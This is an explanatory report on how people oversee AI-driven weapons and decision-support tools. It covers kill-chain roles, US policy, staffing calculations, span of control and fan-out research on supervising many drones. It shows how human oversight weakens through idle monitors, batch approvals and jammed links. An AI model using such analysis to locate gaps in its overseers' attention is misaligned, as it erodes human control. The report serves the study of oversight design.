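# Coordinating human oversight of many AI-driven battlefield systems: chains of command, clearances and allies

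## Who the humans in the loop are, and how military authority works

Human oversight of AI-driven weapons means that people have the duty and the means to approve, watch or stop what those weapons do. The subject covers two kinds of technology. An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, chooses some of its actions without further human input, such as a drone that searches an area and attacks what it recognises. AI decision support is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans for people to act on.

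A single strike can involve eight or more people. Most of them are overseers, by which this report means anyone with a duty to approve, watch or stop an AI-driven system, whatever their rank or employer. Governments tend to describe this safeguard as if it were one person. In June 2026, for example, an official of the Pentagon (the US defence department, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) told Bloomberg News that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

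### One strike, eight people

US targeting doctrine breaks an attack on a fleeting target into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a US-led coalition is flying an unarmed surveillance drone over a valley, and recognition software on its video feed marks a shape under some trees as a possible rocket launcher.

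In the "find" step, the sensor operator, who steers the drone's camera, notices the mark and zooms in. In the "fix" step, an analyst, who may be in another building or on another continent, compares the picture with older images and intercepted radio traffic, concludes that the shape is a launcher and works out its coordinates. In the "track" step, the sensor operator keeps the camera on the launcher while the analyst counts the people who come and go nearby.

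"Target" is the step where people decide. Staff officers choose a weapon to use against the launcher, in this case a loitering munition, which is a small aircraft that circles over an area and then dives onto its target. A legal adviser considers whether the launcher is a lawful military objective and whether the likely civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. An allied liaison officer, whose country has troops in the valley, checks where those troops are and whether her government allows its forces to help. The approving commander hears all this and decides. He can do so because a superior has delegated to him the authority for this class of target. If there were more civilians near the launcher, he might have to ask a higher headquarters.

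Before anyone can "engage", an airspace controller clears a corridor so that the munition does not hit a helicopter. The weapon operator launches the munition, follows its video and can abort the strike until the last seconds. Afterwards the sensor operator and the analyst "assess" the damage, and the commander decides whether to strike again.

The eighth person is an engineer at the company that supplies the recognition software. Last month she changed how confident the software must be before it marks a shape. Nobody consults her about the launcher, but the sensor operator might have missed it under the old setting.

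Two soldiers with a small attack drone may do most of these jobs between them, while a strike that planners prepare for days involves many more people. In the valley, several people can stop or delay the attack on different grounds. The analyst can withdraw the identification, the controller can deny use of the airspace, the liaison officer can invoke her country's limits, and the weapon operator can abort. Any one of them could satisfy a promise to keep "a human" in the loop, though they may not all have the same evidence. The liaison officer, for example, may lack the clearance (official permission to see secret information) for the radio intercepts.

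### In, on and out of the loop

The three loop terms describe a person's role in a machine's action. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes the definitions from *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report by Bonnie Docherty and colleagues, and most writers use similar ones.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the machine takes it. On the US Reaper drone, for example, a crew on the ground must release each missile. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person watching it intervenes. The Phalanx gun on many warships, in its automatic mode, detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles, and a sailor can order it to hold fire. With humans out of the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets without human input. Israel's Harpy munition flies to an area, searches for radar signals and dives onto the transmitter without further contact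 with its launch crew.

The categories are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives an example from crewed aviation that involves older automation and no AI. When a US Navy F/A-18 leaves a carrier by catapult, the flight computer sets the climb and the pilot keeps both hands off the stick. The Navy's flight manual tells the pilot to "remain out of the loop" and to monitor the launch closely. Under the Human Rights Watch definitions, however, this pilot is on the loop, because the pilot monitors the launch and can take over.

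A person can also move from one position to another without any change to the machine. Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that commanders under time pressure will bundle many machine recommendations into one approval. A commander who does this is still formally in the loop, but he knows little about each item he approves, so in effect he supervises from on the loop. Hill and Gerras reason from the psychology of overload and cite no trial of such a system, though a queue of recommendations would be enough to cause the bundling they describe.

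### Who answers to whom

The approving commander's power over the strike comes from the chain of command, the line of authority along which orders pass down and responsibility passes up. In US operations, it runs from the president to the defence secretary, then to a combatant commander, and then through subordinate headquarters to the unit. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that there are eleven combatant commands, some for regions and some for specific tasks. A commander can delegate authority to a subordinate but remains responsible for what the subordinate does with it.

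Unity of command is the principle that all forces with one purpose answer to one commander. Without it, two commanders with equal authority over the same valley can give contradictory orders, and each can assume that the other is watching the road. Even in a small strike like this one, not everyone answers to the same commander. The sensor operator, the weapon operator and the controller may all come under one joint commander, but the analyst may work for an intelligence agency, the engineer works for a company under a contract, and the liaison officer takes orders from her own government. Where a single commander isn't possible, US doctrine calls instead for "unity of effort", cooperation towards a shared aim among people who have no common superior. This cooperation depends on agreement, which any party can withdraw.

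Within one country's forces, owning a unit is also separate from controlling it. Suppose that the drone in the valley belongs to a US Air Force squadron. The Air Force owns the squadron in that it recruits, trains, pays and disciplines the crews and maintains the aircraft. But the combatant commander for the region chooses their targets, acting through subordinates to whom he can give two different degrees of authority.

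Operational control is the wider of the two. Whoever holds it can organise the squadron, assign it missions, set its objectives and attach it to another force, though the owner normally keeps control of matters such as discipline, internal organisation and unit training. Tactical control covers only the detailed direction of movements and manoeuvres for a particular mission. An army brigade that gets tactical control of the drone for an afternoon can send it up the valley and tell the crew what to look at, but it cannot split up the squadron or keep the aircraft for next week's operation. The same drone can therefore have an owner, a commander with operational control and another with tactical control at the same time, each with legitimate authority over it.

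Officers worked out these distinctions for crews and vehicles, and it is not obvious how they apply to software. Changing the confidence setting in the recognition software could count as maintenance, which is the owner's responsibility, or as direction of the mission, which is the brigade's. The question hardly arises with a crewed aircraft, because the pilot relies on their own judgement rather than on a setting that someone else can change.

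The gap between owner and user may soon widen. In September 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would build and supply autonomous systems for the whole US military. Its planners want combatant commanders to choose their own mix of machines and use them in combat, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations. A new combatant command also needs authority from Congress.

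### What US policy requires

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This requirement is about design. A weapon has to leave room for human judgement, but nobody has to approve each shot, and the directive's glossary does not define "appropriate". A missile system might need a crew to release every missile, while a defensive gun might need only a commander's decision to switch it on. Kahn defends the loose wording on the grounds that it fits every kind of system and that people stay responsible however autonomous the machine is. But it also means that the public assurance of a human always in the loop goes further than the directive requires.

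The directive defines its own categories of weapon and does not use the phrase "in the loop". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that an operator can interrupt before the damage becomes unacceptable. These correspond roughly to a human in, out of and on the loop, respectively. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a type of tank. A single selection can therefore cover many vehicles.

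Most new autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before the forces field it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised ones that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported when the 2023 version came out.

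The directive has little on oversight by several people at once. It refers to "commanders and operators" in the plural, and it requires those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to act with appropriate care and within the law of war. The military services must design the weapons, test them and certify that operators have had the right training. Combatant commanders must use the weapons within the limits of the weapons' approval. That last duty settles part of the software question, since a weapon needs another senior review after a substantial change to its algorithms. But the directive has no rule for dividing judgement among the people involved in a single strike or for handling disagreements between them, and it sets no limit on how many weapons one of them may supervise.

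It also has a narrow scope, excluding unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon system. In the valley, it covers the loitering munition but not the surveillance drone. It covers the recognition software only if the software is part of a weapon system, so a stand-alone tool that ranks targets is excluded, however much the commander relies on it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes to close this gap by treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. That would bring in the analyst and the engineer, but it would also make the system under review far larger.

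The text is due to change. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the latest update. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The aim is partly to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline fell in early September. Officials were still working on the revision late that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian account of Washington Post reporting. Press searches have found no new text since.

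### Why the loop is a poor picture of many systems

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop using the loop metaphor. He argues that it suits a single machine that repeats a single decision, but is misleading once many people and machines feed into one another.

DiNapoli argues in part that nobody can say where a loop begins and ends. In his example, a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes switching the system on and steering, but is on the loop, watching, if it covers only speed and distance. The same ambiguity arises with the US Air Force's planned "loyal wingman", an uncrewed jet that takes general instructions from a pilot flying nearby. Some would put that pilot in the loop and some on it, and DiNapoli cites Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, who considers a person out of the loop if they give only the initial order. The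 military ethicist Joseph Chapa found that all three labels could fit an imagined swarm of drones.

The terms also don't specify how much the person must do. Someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on counts as in the loop, just as someone who weighs the evidence does. DiNapoli's real example is the US Army's C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies each target but has so little time that some critics consider the operator out of the loop.

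The idea of a human in the loop also draws attention to whoever is nearest the trigger and leaves out the people who designed and installed the system. DiNapoli's example is a crewed ship with no AI on board, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew. Federal accident investigators then found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. In the mode then in use, one station on the bridge could take over the steering from another unilaterally, and the sailors lost track of who had it.

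He overstates the case when he writes, citing Chapa, that the loop appears nowhere in Pentagon policy. That is true of Directive 3000.09, but the phrase does appear in the US targeting doctrine that officers approved in April 2026. The Pentagon has not published the doctrine, but Bloomberg has seen it. According to NDTV, it describes today's practice as "human in the loop" and anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. The term is still adequate for describing one action by one machine.

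For everything larger, DiNapoli would judge the whole network of people and machines by whether humans keep meaningful control of it, from design through to use. That fits the valley much better than a loop does. But anyone applying such a standard also faces the harder question of whose control counts when the analyst, the commander, the engineer and the ally each hold part of it.

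## Why one overseer for every system stops working as numbers grow

Giving every autonomous system its own overseer would be the simplest way to keep the promise of a human in the loop. The argument that this breaks down at scale has four premises. Factories can build machines faster than armies can train people. Every decision takes some human time. Overseers' decisions affect one another, so they sometimes have to consult. The time and radio links for consulting are limited.

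All four need some correction, and the corrections change what kind of failure to expect.

### Machines multiply faster than trained people

By September 2026 the US Army had fielded 10,000 small one-way attack drones, which fly into their targets and explode, and was fielding 30,000 more. That was enough for every squad, the Army's smallest unit, but the Army now lacked enough qualified pilots, according to Military Times' *As experimental drone battalion ends, Army aims to push drones* (2026). In Defense Daily's *Military Services Lag In Training Drone Operators, Former DIU Official Says*, a former official of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon technology office, said that the Army and the Marine Corps were each training "dozens" of operators a year when they needed thousands.

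Ukraine shows that a country can do much better. A course there takes 39 days for a basic quadcopter and close to two months for a first-person-view drone, which the pilot steers through its camera, according to Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*. Matlack and Gill (2026), in *Teaching the humans in the loop*, report that three Ukrainian non-profit groups have trained more than 250,000 people in drone-related skills since 2022, and that Russia aims to train 1.5 million operators by 2030. The Ukrainian counts vary a lot, but even the defence ministry's figure of just over 5,000 for 2025, reported in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine trained 5,000 drone operators in 2025* (2026), is far more than dozens. That figure presumably covers fewer kinds of course.

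Ukraine's drone production is still well ahead of its supply of pilots. The country made more than four million drones in 2025 and wants to make more than seven million in 2026 (Wall, 2026, *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*). Pilots and unit commanders told Kyiv Post that it had between 25,000 and 40,000 active drone pilots. Seven million new drones in a year would be 175 to 280 per pilot.

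But no pilot has to watch 200 drones at once, because most of these drones are expendable. A pilot flies one until it is lost and then launches the next, perhaps one every day or two. The researcher Kateryna Bondar says in WHQR's *As small attack drones become vital in warfare* (2026) that Ukrainians treat them "as bullets". Assuming for illustration that each of the seven million drones spent an hour in the air before its loss, about 800 would be flying at any moment. Even 25,000 pilots could cover those in shifts.

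So the premise holds only for systems that are active at the same time. That number depends on how long each machine stays out as well as how many are built. If each stayed out for ten hours, Ukraine would have about 8,000 in the air at once. Operators also need continual training. *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a guest commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, cites an estimate that drones need software, sensor and radio updates every six to twelve weeks, and each update can require more training.

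A unit can have enough people to operate its drones but too little attention to spare for them. Seck (2025), in *No drones for Army squads, teams, 25th Infantry Division leader says*, reports that Colonel Dave Lamborn, who commands a US Army brigade in Hawaii, said squads already had enough to do and that platoons, with about three dozen soldiers, were the smallest units that should operate drones. Brigades in another division had 300 to 400 drones each at the time, and a brigade can have 5,000 soldiers, so there was no shortage of people. In the summer of 2025, a few months before Lamborn spoke, Hegseth had promised attack drones to every squad, WHQR reports, and the Army has kept to that plan.

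### Each decision takes human time

Even the smallest drone can require up to six people to control and maintain, unless it follows a pre-programmed path, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 article from The Economist. At that rate, a thousand drones would occupy up to 6,000 people. But the figure is a maximum, and it includes maintenance staff who have no say over what the drone attacks, so it is of little use for estimating how long an overseer needs to make a decision.

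Software has cut that time. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI decision support for targeting, gathers sensor data, highlights possible targets and passes strike requests up the chain of command. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that an Army corps using Maven and about 20 people had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had the help of more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to reach a thousand good decisions an hour. At that rate, a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, leaving none for a second person to check it.

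AI tools save time mostly in the work before the decision, such as finding and matching images. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign against Iran in 2026, said that AI tools had cut processes that took hours or days to seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A July 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes him. If those decisions involve any judgement, they take some time that software cannot eliminate.

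Faster tools can also produce more decisions. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. A tool that halves the time per target but doubles the number of targets saves its overseers no time.

### Decisions affect one another

A thousand overseers, one for each system, would be expensive, and their decisions can also conflict. Two overseers can send munitions at the same truck or fly drones through the same gap in the hills. The military term for preventing this is deconfliction, which means keeping friendly forces from colliding with, jamming or firing on one another.

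The Russian V2U attack drone shows how machines can depend on each other. According to The Straits Times, each V2U in a group has wings of a different colour, which fixes its place in a queue for targets. If one drone misses, the next takes over its target. But a drone that loses sight of the one in front may jump the queue, and those behind follow it. These drones are a single group following one plan, so the example is only indirect evidence about people who make separate decisions.

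One good objection to this premise is that commanders can give each overseer a separate patch of ground or height band, where most decisions will concern nobody else. Software can also keep routes apart without overseers having to talk to each other, and RUSI counts this among the tasks it should handle for an operator with several drones. That leaves the cases that cross a boundary. It is hard to say how common these are, but their share surely depends on how crowded the area is.

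### Time and radio links are short

Jamming is now an ordinary part of drone warfare. Kyiv Post reports that a Ukrainian flight simulator reproduces the loss of contact that pilots typically suffer in the last moments of an attack on a target that has a jammer. The US Army plans to train soldiers at their home bases for jammed links, according to MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones*. Links among drones also limit swarms, which are groups of autonomous systems that coordinate with one another and take tasks as a group. Some Ukrainian analysts told The Economist that mature swarms of a few dozen drones were two or three years away, largely because their data-sharing networks are hard to enlarge.

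These links connect a machine to its operator or to other machines. Two overseers may still be able to talk to each other because they sit in the same room or share a cable that a jammer near the target can't disrupt. But if they reach an agreement after the drone has lost contact, they can't change what it does.

Not every decision is urgent either. Planners can take days to discuss whether to strike a bridge. The premise applies mainly to moving targets, defence against incoming weapons and small drones near a jammer. These are also the uses for which armies most want autonomy.

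### A thousand systems, worked through

A simple calculation shows what the premises imply together. All of its inputs are invented.

Suppose 1,000 systems are active and each needs a human decision every 10 minutes, such as whether to attack, leave the search area or ignore a doubtful object. That makes 100 decisions a minute. If each decision takes one person one minute, 100 people are busy at all times.

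Now suppose 1 decision in 10 affects another overseer's system, and the two overseers consult for 2 minutes each time. There are 10 such consultations a minute, and each uses 4 minutes of human time, so another 40 people are busy, bringing the total to 140.

A shift of exactly 140 overseers would be too small, because decisions don't arrive evenly and people need breaks. If overseers are busy 70% of the time, the force needs 200 on shift, or one for every five systems. Round-the-clock cover in three shifts takes 600 people, not counting cover for leave and sickness.

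Assigning one overseer to each system would put 1,000 people on shift to do the same work, each busy 14% of the time. Those 1,000 people would form 499,500 possible pairs who might need to talk, compared with 19,900 pairs among 200 people. The number of pairs among n people is n(n − 1)/2, so ten times as many people make about a hundred times as many pairs.

Assigning one overseer to each of 1,000 drones takes 800 more people than assigning one to every five. The arrangement fails because the force has to find those extra people, the overseers spend most of their time waiting rather than being overworked, and each must know which of 999 colleagues to call. The number of possible pairs of overseers overstates the last problem, since most pairs will never have anything to discuss. But someone who looks after five neighbouring drones can settle a conflict between two of them without calling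 anyone, whereas with one overseer per drone the same conflict always takes a conversation.

The answer of 200 depends heavily on the inputs, as these variations show.

| Change to the example | Busy deciding | Busy consulting | Overseers on shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| 1 decision in 100 needs consultation | 100 | 4 | 149 |
| 1 decision in 2 needs consultation | 100 | 200 | 429 |
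| A decision takes 10 seconds | 17 | 40 | 81 |
| The overseer first needs a minute to catch up | 200 | 40 | 343 |

When software cuts a decision to 10 seconds, consultation makes up about 70% of the remaining work. Better targeting tools therefore leave coordination as the main limit on force size.

Crowding adds to the number of overseers needed. If the force doubles to 2,000 systems over twice the area, it needs 400 overseers. If all 2,000 operate in the original area instead, each system has twice as many neighbours and perhaps 1 decision in 5 needs consultation, so the force needs 514 overseers.

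The last row of the table is the best argument for one overseer per system. Someone who has followed a single drone all morning knows what it has seen. An overseer watching five may have to look back through the video before deciding, and if that takes a minute each time, the apparent saving is much smaller. The number of machines one person can handle has to be found by experiment. The next section covers those experiments and fan-out, a formula for estimating the number.

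### What idle overseers miss

An overseer who is busy 14% of the time spends more than eight and a half minutes of every ten waiting. This matters more for an overseer on the loop than for one in the loop. An overseer in the loop may be slow to work out what is going on, but can't miss the machine's request for approval. An overseer on the loop gets no such prompt, so if their attention lapses, nobody intervenes.

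People are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was studying radar duty, had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. This was a laboratory task with no AI and nothing at stake, and a drone overseer has more to do than watch a dial. But an idle overseer on the loop has much the same job, since a good autonomous system will rarely need stopping.

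One remedy is to give idle overseers other duties. Soldiers in a squad have plenty, as Lamborn pointed out, but then they have to divide their attention between the drone, a rifle and a radio. Another is to have fewer overseers and keep them busier, but if they get too busy they may start approving recommendations in batches, as Hill and Gerras fear. A sensible level of activity lies somewhere between 14% and 100%, and the 70% in the example is a guess at it.

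### A hierarchy cuts the links

Armies have long handled the problem of too many pairs by having people report to a superior, who deals with anything that concerns more than one of them. Each superior can effectively direct only a limited number of subordinates or systems, known as the span of control.

If each coordinator supervises at most five people, 200 overseers need 40 coordinators. Those 40 need 8 above them, the 8 need 2, and the 2 need 1. This adds only 51 people and creates 250 links, because everyone except the person at the top has one link upwards. That is a manageable number compared with the 19,900 possible pairs among 200 overseers.

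This hierarchy can be slow to settle disputes. Two overseers under the same coordinator can get a ruling after one step, but two from opposite halves of the organisation have no common superior below the top, so their dispute has to climb four levels. If each level takes a minute to hear the case and pass it on, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers nearly seven kilometres before anyone can settle it.

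The top coordinator may also become a bottleneck. The example has 10 consultations a minute. Suppose that 1 in 10 ends in disagreement and that disputes arise between random pairs of overseers. About half of the disputes would reach the top coordinator, or one every two minutes. If each ruling takes two minutes, the coordinator has no time for anything else.

Commanders put neighbouring units under the same superior because neighbours are the most likely to get in each other's way, so most disputes are settled one or two levels up the chain of command. This works well for infantry companies, which stay roughly where their orders put them, but less reliably for drones that cross several units' boundaries in a few minutes. A hierarchy also needs a common superior with the authority to settle the dispute, and overseers don't always have one.

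### When decisions arrive together

The example assumes a steady flow, but the pace of a war varies. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the first day's total a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), citing CSIS figures, reports that after three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, less than half the first day's total.

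These are counts of targets, not human decisions. Planners had probably chosen many of the first day's targets before the war began, and approving one strike can involve several people. The number of overseers is also unclear. More than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), but many of them presumably never approve a strike. A thousand targets a day is less than one a minute, far below the 100 decisions a minute in the invented example. The campaign shows that demand comes in peaks, but not how a force would cope with a thousand autonomous systems.

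In the example, suppose an enemy attack makes all 1,000 systems raise a decision at the same moment. Each decision takes an average of 1.4 minutes of human time, including consultation, so the burst creates 1,400 minutes of work. If all 200 overseers drop everything else and skip their breaks, they need 7 minutes to handle it. Because ordinary decisions keep arriving, the backlog takes about 23 minutes to clear. If the systems converge on the same place and half of the decisions need consultation, the burst alone takes 15 minutes.

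A thousand overseers would deal with the original burst in about a minute and a half, provided that the colleagues they need are free. The idle people in the larger group are therefore partly a reserve, which is an advantage of having one overseer per system. A force that wanted every decision in the burst made within two minutes would need 700 overseers. On a quiet day they would be busy only 20% of the time, and they would again face the long waits in which people stop paying attention. Staffing for the average load would avoid those waits but produce queues.

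Systems can ease this problem by ranking their requests by urgency, so that those with less urgent ones circle and wait. But small drones with short battery lives can't wait long, and systems defending against incoming missiles can't wait at all.

### Limits set beforehand, or people who step in

People who can't make every decision during an operation can make more of them in advance. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in a 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that people exercise their most important control when they design a system and set its limits. He thinks last-minute human override is least reliable where the stakes are highest, because the overseer has no more information than the machine, less capacity to process it and much more stress.

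Santoro gives the example of a white van. Intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one. They judge it by its movements, its timing and how far it departs from local habits. If those cues are regular enough to guide a person, Santoro says, programmers can in principle put them into a model. Someone must still weigh the risk of missing a real threat against the risk of attacking a harmless van. He wants commanders and politicians to settle that trade-off beforehand through doctrine and rules of engagement, so that it doesn't vary with whoever is on shift. Operators would then monitor the system as a whole and step in if its pattern of attacks drifted from what its designers expected.

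The staffing case for setting limits in advance is strong, but the limits reduce staff by less than they reduce decisions. Suppose a force has 1,000 systems and the limits settle 9 in 10 decisions, so that only 10 a minute reach a person. If those took no longer than the average decision does now, the force would need 20 overseers instead of 200. But the remaining decisions will be the difficult ones. If they take 5 minutes each and half of them need consultation, the force needs 100 overseers.

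In *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that the main danger comes from people becoming less engaged, not simply from machines becoming more autonomous. They consider passive oversight with diffuse responsibility the worst combination. They want compulsory human checkpoints when a situation escalates past a set threshold, outputs that overseers can understand, and logs that others can audit.

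They could reply to Santoro that his monitors have the same passive job they warn about. Someone who watches a thousand machines for drift and almost never finds any is in the same position as Mackworth's volunteers. Santoro answers that assistive software would help operators detect drift. That may work, but some of the monitoring would then depend on another piece of software, which can also fail.

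Santoro has a better answer about checkpoints, because a compulsory pause gives an overseer no new information and, under time pressure, may produce only a quick "yes". To prevent this, Annett and Giordano would require overseers to understand and question the output, but questioning takes time. In the staffing example, a checkpoint that adds one minute to every decision raises the number of overseers needed from 200 to 343. Checkpoints are practical only if they are rare, which depends on where someone sets the threshold.

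The usual objection to control by design is that war is too varied for any model to foresee every situation. Santoro replies that if a case is too new for a model with extensive data, one exhausted person is unlikely to handle it better. This is a fair point when the overseer has only seconds to act, but a much weaker one when the person can delay, ask a colleague or send another drone to look. Annett and Giordano add that when a system chooses the options on the screen, it narrows what its overseer considers. So a person may fail in a new situation partly because the system has presented it badly.

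Santoro notes that military law already distinguishes between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and he would extend those distinctions to engineers and procurement officers. Annett and Giordano fear that spreading responsibility over a system's whole life will leave gaps in which nobody is clearly to blame. A court could use Santoro's scheme to grade each person's fault once that fault is established. With hundreds of overseers and several design teams, it may be harder to find out whose decision caused the harm. The audit logs would help with that, both in applying Santoro's scheme and in narrowing the gaps that Annett and Giordano fear.

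The two positions are closer than they sound. At the highest levels of autonomy, Annett and Giordano also put human control into design, testing before use and limits in doctrine. Jamming also moves control to before launch, when somebody has to choose whether a drone that reaches a checkpoint without a working link will wait, turn back or carry on. The Jerusalem Post's *Factories can now build drones faster than armies can learn to use*, an opinion piece that promotes the software of the drone company XTEND, recommends that the drone carry on within limits its operator has already set. That suits the company's product, but it's also hard to see how a requirement for real-time approval could work without a link, except as a rule to stop.

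The practical disagreement is therefore about what overseers should do while the links work, and neither essay cites an experiment on it. Control by design has one weakness that more staff would not fix, which is that a bad setting affects all 1,000 systems at once, whereas tired people make different mistakes at different times. Monitoring would have to catch such a fault early, and an individual overseer is badly placed to do so. If a fault spoils 1 decision in 200, each of the 200 overseers in the example, handling 30 decisions an hour, meets a bad one about every seven hours, which looks like bad luck. Together they meet 30 an hour, but only someone who can see everyone's results can easily spot the pattern.

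## One person supervising many machines: the formula and the trials

The main alternative to one overseer for every system is to have each operator supervise several machines that run unattended part of the time. How many one person can handle depends on how long each machine can run unattended and how much attention it then needs. The estimate of this number, called fan-out, works well for tasks such as setting routes. It has a serious flaw for decisions to use force, because designers can raise fan-out by giving operators less time to think.

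### Neglect time and interaction time

The formula comes from Olsen and Goodrich, two computer scientists at Brigham Young University. Their 2003 paper, *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, starts from the way a robot's performance declines after its user stops paying attention to it. They imagined a simple robot that travels in whatever direction its user chooses and stops at the first tree or rock. It makes good progress just after an instruction, but the longer the user ignores it, the more likely it is to have stopped.

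The user decides what level of performance is acceptable, and neglect time is how long the robot stays above that level without attention. Interaction time is how long the user then needs to get it going again, including working out what has gone wrong and giving the instruction. Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term "interaction effort" because most of the work is thinking, which nobody can time exactly.

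Suppose a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention. It takes up one minute in every ten, or a tenth of its user's time, so ten such robots would take up all of it. In general, a robot takes up a fraction of the user's time equal to the interaction time divided by the sum of the two times. Fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

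The "+ 1" is the robot that the user is dealing with while the others work alone.

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the robots are alike, that they work independently and that each one needs help just as the user finishes with the last. Olsen and Goodrich give several reasons why the real number will be lower. A third robot adds nothing if there are only two targets, and robots in a crowded area block each other. The user also has to remember what every robot was doing, so each interaction takes longer as the number of robots grows, which worsens the formula's inputs.

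Neglect time also depends on the density of obstacles and on the user's trust, not only on the machine. Users who distrust a robot intervene earlier than they need to. Designers can lengthen neglect time without any real gain by slowing the robot down. It then takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so it can go longer without attention and its fan-out rises, but it covers no more ground.

The definition of acceptable performance matters even more. Olsen and Goodrich mention a robot that appears effective because it is closing quickly on its goal, but is actually entering a dead end. The military equivalent would be a drone that flies straight and fast towards the wrong truck and, by a measure based on speed, needs no attention.

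Researchers can test a fan-out estimate by adding robots until the group's performance stops improving, or by giving an operator more robots than one person can use and counting how many are working properly at any moment. Olsen and Wood later rearranged the formula in *Fan-out*. They measured fan-out and how long robots stay active, then used both to calculate interaction effort, which they couldn't observe directly.

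### Machines that wait

Real machines don't take turns. Two may need help at once, or one may need help without the operator noticing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time to the formula. A machine waits in a queue while the operator deals with another one. It also waits if the operator has lost track of events and doesn't realise that it needs anything. And it waits while the operator works out what to do, but interaction time already includes that delay. The revised formula adds only the first two:

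fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The formula counts each second a machine waits as a second of the operator's attention, although an operator who has failed to notice a problem may be doing nothing. Cummings and Mitchell justify this by arguing that a waiting machine is already performing below the acceptable level. They present the result as a more cautious upper limit, not a prediction of how many machines someone could control.

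They tested the idea on 12 volunteers, most of them officers or officer cadets, none of whom had operated drones in service. Each volunteer supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones followed planned routes to their targets, and the volunteers changed the plans when something unexpected happened. During the mission, the volunteers also answered questions from a simulated superior. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13.

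Three volunteers used each of the four versions of the software. The simplest showed the schedule as a table of times, and the second showed it as a coloured timeline. The third added warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. In these three, the volunteer armed and fired the weapons. The fourth armed and fired them automatically unless the volunteer vetoed it within 30 seconds, so the volunteer was on the loop rather than in the loop.

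Interactions averaged 81.5 seconds, and waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds. Waits caused by a problem the volunteer hadn't noticed averaged 263.7 seconds. Some volunteers forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, and others let a drone fly into a danger area without trying to redirect it. These lapses caused 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

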